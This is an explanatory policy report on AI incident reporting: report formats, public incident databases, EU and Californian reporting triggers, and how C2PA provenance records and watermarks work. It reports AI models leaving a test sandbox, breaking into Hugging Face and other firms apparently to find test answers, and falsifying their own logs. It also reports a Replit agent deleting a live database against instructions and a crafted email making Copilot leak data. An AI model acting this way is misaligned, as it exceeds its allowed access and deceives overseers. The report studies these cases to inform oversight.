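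Under the code, the first report can omit the analysis of causes, which developers add later. The law firm act legal's commentary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect an incident report form to have a clear field for whether the report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems has this field.

The fourth format, proposed in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) for the Georgetown research centre CSET, is the only one of the four that calls for the system's model card, system card and datasheet. An investigator could use these to compare the failure with what the developer had tested and warned about. The proposal would require companies to report near misses as well as harm, but reporting unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to any event would stay voluntary.

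| | OECD | EU, high-risk systems (draft) | EU, general-purpose models | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Dates of incident, detection and company's awareness | Start and end dates, chain of events | Start and end dates |
| System identity | Name, version and organisation (optional) | Name, purpose, registration number, software version and more | The model, and evidence of its involvement | Model card, system card and datasheet |
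| Cause | Choices such as "direct cause" or "human error"; links to data or model (optional) | Likely cause, then root cause in the final report | Root cause, with inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Technical and other factors, listed separately |
| Harm | Seven types and five levels of severity | Eight categories, such as death or harm to property | Description | Seven types and seven severity factors |
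| People affected | Groups such as consumers or workers (optional) | Estimated number of users | Victim or affected group | Affected people and size of exposed population |

The severity factors in Dixon and Frase's format include how long the harm lasted, how often it happened and whether it can be remedied. These would help a regulator decide which of two incidents to investigate first. The EU's high-risk form classifies harm by type, not severity, so a broken wrist and a permanent disability would both count as harm to a person's health.

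### The Air Canada chatbot on two forms

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a civil tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

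Suppose a researcher with no connection to the airline tries to report the case on the OECD's form and the EU's draft form for high-risk systems. The EU would not normally treat such a chatbot as high-risk, so filling in its form is only an exercise.

| | OECD criteria | EU form for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a refund | The same |
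| Date | November 2022 | Incident: November 2022. Date the company knew it was reportable: **unknown** |
| System | Air Canada's website chatbot. Version: **unknown** | Software version, model and serial number: **unknown** |
| Organisations | Air Canada used it. Developer: **unknown** | Provider and its contact details: **unknown** |
| Harm | Economic, C$650.88, severity "incident" | "Harm to property" or "other" |
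| People affected | Consumer | At least one user. Total: **unknown** |
| Cause | "Direct cause". Link to training data, model or other AI systems: **unknown** | Chatbot's answer contradicted policy. Root cause: **unknown** |
| Response | Airline said it would update the chatbot. Result: **unknown** | Provider's investigation and review of risks: **unknown** |
| Evidence | The tribunal's decision | No separate field |

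The researcher can fill in all seven mandatory OECD criteria, so the report would be valid, but the researcher can't explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, so it isn't clear whether it used machine learning or a script.

Other companies would need to know the cause to decide whether the case concerned them. If someone at Air Canada typed an outdated rule into a script, only the airline had anything to fix, but if a language model invented the rule, every business using the same model for customer service might have had the same problem.

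The whole section for the provider's analysis on the EU form would stay blank. A company could complete that section in an afternoon if it had saved the conversation and recorded the software version. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent investigation agency because some facts may not be apparent when someone first files a report.

### The public collections

Most public incident reports are in a few collections, which differ in how they find events and what they count.

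| Collection | How it finds events | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | More than 750 incidents in 2024 |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) | Software that scans news outlets | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to them | Thousands of entries |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions and manual research | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | More than 2,000 incidents |
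| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries from AIID | The same incidents, with new labels | Depends on AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry (AIR) | Search of 17 types of source, including security advisories and court records | Failures and demonstrated weaknesses of AI agents | 487 records in September 2026 |

The first three collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count some events more than once. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from them to study how organisations respond to AI failures, with one media article representing each entry (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*). The pooled data could include an entry on the Air Canada case from each collection.

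Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) group articles about the same event into one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 of these incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Researchers can classify incidents in the database in several ways, including by the types of harm, organisations and technologies shown in its *CSETv1 Charts*. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these classifications to the whole database. Most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and Wei and Heim think such databases need support from companies and governments before they can contribute much to safety.

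The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* is meant to fill the gaps in classification. It uses a language model to read the news reports behind each AIID incident and label the type of harm and its severity, then shows the results as charts. TIME reports that the method has yet to be fully validated. Because the tracker uses AIID's incidents, a trend that appears in both has only one source.

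*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) is the newest collection and has the strictest evidence requirements. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records, each with a source and a word-for-word supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

The registry also separates actual harm from demonstrations, a difference that matters to anyone assessing risk. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That case is a demonstration because there was no record of harm to a customer.

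### Why their counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on how widely people use AI, how often it harms them and how many of those harms somebody records:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose triage tools rank 1 million patients in one year and harm 1 in 10,000, or 100 people. If 5% of the cases reach the news, a database gains five incidents. The next year, the tools rank 4 million patients and harm 1 in 20,000, or 200 people. Journalists have become more interested, so 10% of the cases reach the news and the database gains 20 incidents. The count has quadrupled, although each patient is half as likely to be harmed.

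Public databases rarely have figures for the first and last of these terms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that news-based collections favour dramatic events and those reported in English. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's website, opens with an obvious news story about a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. If a chatbot cost 10,000 passengers €83 each, the total loss would be the same, but most of them would probably never contact a journalist.

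Even if a database captured every news report, its counts would depend on what it treats as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which American users sought support and chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

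Six of the 12 entries described individual cases and three described safety tests, so almost all of the estimated conversations must come from the other three entries, one of which concerned a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries grew sixfold in a year, while the estimated number of conversations grew at least 5,000-fold. Much of the increase in conversations may reflect OpenAI's decision to publish a figure.

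A few prolific sources can also distort the results. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 24% of the 336 AIR records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself. One security website was the first source for 75 of these records. Without those records, the share rises to 31%, and without records from the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%.

Comparisons between types of system are also risky. In the same 336 records, the share with actual harm was 54% for fully autonomous agents and 8% for those that need a person's approval. Approval may well make agents safer, but these figures can't show that, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Only two of the records for agents that need approval came from real attacks or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 for the fully autonomous ones. The other records for agents that need approval were mostly weaknesses that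 researchers had found or demonstrated, which seldom involve harm.

More reports alone would not solve this. Kumar and colleagues note that ASRS, with its two million reports, warns readers not to use them to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. In the triage example, harm doubled while use quadrupled, so the trend would be "mitigating", which means that use is growing and harm per use is falling. Comparing periods also cancels out some of the bias in the sources if the bias stays the same. If the figures for harm or use are too uncertain, the analyst should call the trend "unclassifiable". That will often be the right label, because AI companies rarely publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes.

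## Which incidents must be reported, and which fall outside the rules?

European and American rules mostly require a report only after an AI system has caused serious harm. Near misses are usually exempt, and so are small harms to large numbers of people. In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested broke into the systems of several outside organisations, and California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known case.

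### Triggers and deadlines

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers providers of high-risk systems, which would include the triage vendor. The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the law firm act legal lists the code's deadlines. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, and the AGORA database of AI laws gives its enacted wording in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a 72-hour reporting deadline when she signed the act in December 2025.

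| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
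| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | AI Office |
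| SB 53 | Theft of, changes to or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | 15 days* | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | 15 days* | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | 15 days* | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days* | Office of Emergency Services |
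| RAISE Act | The same four kinds as SB 53 | 72 hours | New York State |

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Suppose the European rules already applied to the triage tool when it misjudged the man with chest pain. If he survived his heart attack, the vendor would have to tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if he died. The vendor would have to report sooner if it had already established that the tool probably contributed, and it could send an incomplete report first. It would then have to investigate, and to tell the authority before altering the tool in a way that might obscure the cause. The authority would have seven days to take appropriate measures. If a nurse had caught the mistake in time, the vendor would not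 have to report it.

Medical devices are a large exception. If the triage tool counts as one, Article 73 requires its vendor to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the heart attack would fall under the separate rules for medical devices. Article 73 similarly limits what providers must report if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so vendors probably have no reports to make under Article 73 yet. The Commission was due to issue guidance on the article by 2 August 2025. It published a draft later that year, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

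Developers that follow the code of practice must update the AI Office every four weeks until they have resolved an incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The code's five-day reporting deadline is unusual because it applies whether or not anyone has been injured. If someone stole a model's weights, for example, the developer would have to report the theft even if the thief had not yet used them.

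### Reading California's definition

Under SB 53, the same theft would be reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury. Loss of control has the same condition, and one injury is enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable only if the danger is much larger, on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm.

Accounts of the law differ, partly because it contains two definitions of an incident. The second applies only to whistleblower protections, and it also covers stolen model weights that lead to property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly quotes this second definition when discussing reporting. The law excludes safety evaluations only in its provision on deception, so a model that injured someone during a test could still trigger a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's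 Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes another common error by describing the exclusion as general.

All frontier developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty if they don't. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

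Employees are another possible source of information about incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the law's new protections to cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

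The public cannot request the incident reports under the state's public-records law. The office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

That report may contain very little. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a legislator asked the office whether it had received any reports through the portal. Its representative said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but did not mention any reports, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anonymity will also be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. Describing an incident in enough detail to be useful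 to other developers would probably reveal the company involved.

### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of reporting criteria would pick out serious AI incidents. They drew on rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and narrowed 27 possible criteria to eight. They wanted to decide which incidents need attention from other countries, a narrower question than which ones a developer should report to its own regulator.

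An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. The assessor escalates immediately if the incident involves help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control, even if no harm has followed. Otherwise, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of harm, cross-border spread, irreversible cross-border damage, and near misses.

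| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed cyber-espionage with help from AI; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

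The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well for the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues say that both cases escalated once the assessor combined many small harms. But their rules require level 4 on a five-level scale, and they say neither case reached that level in any single category of harm. The escalations therefore seem to depend on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe, not on the written scale.

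The researchers tested their own framework on ten incidents they had chosen, and other assessors might have reached different results. The test cannot show what share of serious incidents the actual laws would miss, but it helped the researchers identify four patterns in those laws that could cause regulators to miss incidents.

One problem is the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model but not whether the thief later used it to hurt anyone, and the people who see the injury may not know that a stolen model was involved. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues regard California's deception trigger as the only comparable AI rule, although the five-day trigger in the EU's code seems to be another.

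Some thresholds are also hard to apply. The AI Act makes a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" reportable, but a developer can't set its monitoring software to detect one until it has identified all the relevant obligations and decided what a breach of each would look like in its data. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but so high that they exclude many serious incidents. For example, a cyberattack could cause documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still fall well short of both.

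The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, is more practical. Its thresholds for a computer failure include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and a cost above €100,000. A bank can check most of these against its own records on the day of the failure.

### Small harms that add up

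The other two patterns concern harm that is minor in each case but large in total. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, or about 160,000 a day at that rate. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole set would score 4 or 5. A rule applied to each image separately could therefore miss the entire episode.

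DORA requires financial firms to count failures with the same root cause as one incident. Suppose a faulty update to the triage tool delays treatment for three patients at each of 100 hospitals, and none of them suffers serious harm. Under the AI Act, the vendor might have 300 minor events and no duty to report any of them, whereas a rule like DORA's would treat them as one event affecting 300 patients. The EU's code lets developers put several similar incidents in one report, but this seems intended to save paperwork rather than to make minor incidents reportable.

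Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users (some 500,000 people) show signs of serious mental health problems. A chatbot may worsen some of these cases without any single conversation counting as an incident. Requiring a report whenever such users exist would keep the company reporting constantly, but never requiring one on that basis would leave regulators uninformed about a risk they consider important.

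Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing another idea from finance, where firms track fraud losses and raise the alarm when these exceed an agreed level. For example, a regulator might learn that the triage tool normally ranks 3 patients in 1,000 too low and set a limit of 5. If a new version raised the figure to 6, the vendor would have to report the increase before anyone had proved that a patient was harmed. This approach would need agreed definitions and continuous data, which AI companies mostly lack or keep to themselves. It would suit a triage tool better than a chatbot, because a hospital can eventually find out which patients were seriously ill.

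### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and that it had detected and stopped the attack itself. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

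OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the August hearing, OpenAI's representative said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

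Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He didn't go through the four triggers, but three of them clearly would not apply. Nobody had stolen the model's weights and hurt someone as a result. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but there were no reported deaths or injuries. An autonomous cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk under the law, but this one caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

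The deception trigger is harder to rule out. It excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. In late August, after Snow spoke, METR published a report on the incident, which Mission Local says found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law does not specify how to decide whether it did. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack.

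### The case for a narrow law, and its critics

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. The legislature had wanted early warning of catastrophic risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Snow also told the hearing that the companies were cooperating voluntarily and that his office was reviewing the thresholds.

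SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and Newsom's office points out that the law "was designed to be updated". The review must cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It need not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the definition that mattered in the Hugging Face case.

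Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that SB 53 leaves "gaping holes". The state might never hear of a serious cyberattack that did less than $1 billion in damage. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures had probably been more helpful than anything the state would receive under the law.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that it would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Nobody can test these claims, because SB 1047 never took effect. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

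### OpenAI's request for amendments

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

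SB 53 already covers some incidents that happen before a model is released, since its reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The more important change would be to count break-ins even when no one is injured. OpenAI's wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face case, and because it includes the word "could", it might also cover a failed attempt.

The request may also serve OpenAI's interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, says more monitoring would raise costs for newer competitors and create a "moat" around established firms. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in 2025 it warned that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often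 cannot". However, SB 53 applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so most start-ups would be exempt from the new duties unless the state lowered that threshold. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

There is no sign that California has adopted the amendments. The legislature did pass SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed that bill and three others, on AI auditors, child safety and biological threats (Nair, 2026). None of the four bills appears to change SB 53's definition of an incident. In November, the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure.

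### What companies disclosed without a legal duty

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One of the models in the first three cases was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report on it even with a lower threshold for harm.

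Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October.

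These companies told the public far more than the law required, but they chose what to disclose and when. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a break-in at a German website in May, which the company had not made public. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases remain undisclosed, at these companies or at others that have disclosed nothing.

Voluntary disclosure can take months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

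A 15-day deadline would have shortened that delay considerably, but SB 53 would not have applied without a death or injury. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California, not Australia. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered, although data breach laws might. That organisation may have the most urgent need to know, because it has to find out what the model changed or copied.

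The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may test the limits of the AI Act, particularly its research exemption, which some lawyers think protects the companies. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The companies can argue that they meant to test their models in isolation and that the escapes were accidents within exempt research. The Commission could answer that a test stops being isolated once a model enters another company's systems. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model that took part in the same attack. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers should track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the code can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

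### How wide should the triggers be?

The summer's incidents support wider reporting triggers, at least for frontier developers. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in its agents weeks before they reached Hugging Face. A near-miss rule could have required a report at that point. The state might not have known what to do with it, since the emergency office was still writing its procedures for such cases in August. But Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's announcement, and an earlier warning could have led it and other developers to do so sooner. A confidential report to the state would achieve this only if the office passed on the main lesson quickly, without waiting for its annual report.

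A very wide trigger could make important reports hard to find. Suppose the triage tool ranks a million patients a year and makes mistakes in 4.7% of cases, as in the earlier example. If every mistake counted as a near miss, its vendor would file 47,000 reports a year, or about 130 a day. Sidhu and colleagues warn that even a company's internal alerts can be a heavy burden, because people have to separate real incidents from false alarms. A regulator would have to do this for many companies, with less knowledge of each system than the company has.

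Investigations are expensive too. The Next Web reports that METR's work on the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A regulator could not examine thousands of near misses this closely, but it could ask for a few lines about each and investigate only the most worrying.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. In California, reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state can send them to other agencies and to the federal government. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to interpret ambiguous triggers, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", narrowly.

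A better trigger would be an event the developer can observe, such as a model entering an outside organisation's systems without permission. The developer would not need to estimate the eventual harm, and a lawyer would find it harder to argue that nothing reportable had happened. Such a rule would probably not overwhelm the emergency office, which could manage several times the few dozen cases that the main developers publicly disclosed in 2026.

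The same approach needs a stricter filter for products such as the triage tool, which make many small mistakes in normal use. A regulator could require immediate reports of serious harm and of near misses in which a patient with a life-threatening condition received the lowest priority. The vendor could report other errors as a monthly rate and would have to explain any sharp rise. These rules would cover the case of the man with chest pain whom the nurse moved to the front of the queue, without requiring a separate report each time she disagreed with the tool about a sprained ankle.

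## How do content provenance records work?

A developer can attach a signed record to a file, or hide a signal in the picture or text itself. Other tools look for a match in a database of known content, or guess from the content alone whether AI made it. A signed record holds the most information but is easy to lose. A hidden signal is harder to remove but usually shows only that a certain AI system was involved.

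### The parts of a C2PA manifest

A C2PA manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file, such as where a photo was taken. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds. One of the two compulsory kinds lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". C2PA's guidance for developers requires this list to show whether the file is new or began as an existing file opened for editing.

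The other required assertion contains a hash of the file, a short fingerprint like those developers use when they sign a model. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the software signs the claim with a secret key. If someone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If they also change the assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature check fails.

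A signature alone shows only that the signer had a certain key. A certificate links the key to a named holder, such as a camera maker. A certificate authority issues it, as for secure websites, and C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities. A forger could make a certificate in the name of a famous newspaper, but a checker would find that no authority on the list had issued it.

Certificates expire, and authorities can revoke them if a key leaks. A manifest can therefore include a timestamp from an independent service, which proves that the signed file existed while the certificate was still valid. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

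### One photograph, from camera to website

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera records its model, the location, a thumbnail and a hash of the photo in a manifest, which it signs and embeds in the image file. C2PA (2026) uses a similar example in version 2.3 of its specification. A checker recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the signing certificate to the trust list. If the camera was offline, someone can add a timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

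At the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photo. The editing software checks the camera's manifest, saves the result and writes a second manifest, which identifies the original as the "parent" of the new version, lists the edits and contains a new hash. If the editor had pasted in a boat from another photo, the manifest could list that photo as a "component". A prompt typed into an AI tool would be an "input".

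The file now holds two manifests, but only the newer one's hash matches the picture. A checker can still confirm that nobody has altered the camera's statements. It can't recompute the hash of the original photo, which is no longer in the file, so it has to rely on the editing software's earlier check. It also can't tell whether the list of edits is complete. A newspaper that expects a dispute should keep the original.

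The newspaper's website then makes a smaller copy for phones. Readers would see no difference, but the copy has a different hash, so the result of checking its provenance record depends on whether the website's software supports C2PA.

| Stage | What the software adds | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera model, location, hash of the photo | The photo is unchanged since the camera signed it |
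| Editor | Link to the original, list of edits, new hash | The edited version is unchanged since the editing software signed it, and the camera's statements are intact |
| Website that supports C2PA | Record of the resizing, new hash | The small copy is unchanged since the website signed it, and both earlier manifests are intact |
| Website that copies the old manifest | Nothing | The picture doesn't match its manifest |
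| Website that strips the manifest | Nothing | Nothing |

A valid signature shows who made the statements and that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that the picture is true. The signature would still be valid if the photographer had staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood. The newspaper could also print the photo with the wrong caption. The name on the certificate may be the camera maker's, in which case readers learn nothing from it about the photographer.

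A manifest can also have gaps. If someone edits a photo with software that doesn't support C2PA, the next program can still add a new, valid manifest. C2PA says people can then base their trust in the file on the latest signer. This is reasonable if the signer is a newspaper that checked the photo, but a signature that a phone app adds automatically is little evidence of the photo's earlier history.

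### Watermarks in images

An image watermark is a pattern of changes too small to see. In a simple version, software uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, then makes the pixel one step brighter or darker on the usual 256-step scale. The detector uses the same key to recover each pixel's +1 or −1, multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, and averages the results.

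The result is near 0 for an unmarked picture, because the pluses and minuses cancel out, and near 1 for a marked one. In a picture of a million pixels whose brightness varies by about 50 steps, the standard error is 50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05, so an unmarked picture would almost never give a result of 1 by chance. Even if someone cropped out half the picture, the standard error would rise only to about 0.07.

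In older watermarking systems, the detector must line up its pattern with the image's pixels, and resizing or rotating the image can disrupt this alignment. Newer systems therefore use neural networks. Developers typically train one network to add the watermark and another to detect it, and distort the images between these two steps so that the networks learn to handle compression and cropping.

Google's SynthID is a system of this kind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. In the paper's tests, a version for partner companies outperformed other published methods on image quality and resistance to common changes. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for its images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

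### The green-list method for text

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from candidates with different probabilities. In the simplest scheme, which dates from 2023, software splits the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half before each choice, using a secret key and the preceding token. It then slightly raises the scores of all the green tokens.

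If the green words would normally have a combined probability of 50%, adding 0.62 to their scores multiplies their odds by e^0.62, or about 1.86, which raises their probability to 1.86 / 2.86 = 65%. The text still reads normally because this only shifts the model's choice among words that were already suitable.

The detector has the key, so it can recreate each split and count the green words. In a 200-word text by a person, it should find about 100. If it finds 130, it calculates how surprising that would be:

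z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24

The result, z, is how many standard deviations the observed count is above the expected count. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would have a z of 4.24 or more by chance, so this text almost certainly carries the mark.

Suppose someone rewrites the text and only 108 green words remain. Then z = 8 / 7.07 = 1.13, which chance would equal or exceed in about one text in eight, too often to conclude anything. Replacing about half the words at random would be enough to reduce the count to around 108, because changing one word also changes the split for the next.

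The z-score also rises with the length of the text. If 65% of the words are green, z is 0.3 × √n for a text of n words. A 40-word text with 26 green words gives a z of only 1.9, which chance would produce about once in 35 texts. A 1,000-word text with the same share of green words gives 9.5.

The method also depends on the model having several plausible next words. If the model gives one word a probability of 99.9% and that word is red, the boost to the green words will hardly ever change the outcome. This makes the mark weak in short factual answers and in computer code, where a different word could be an error.

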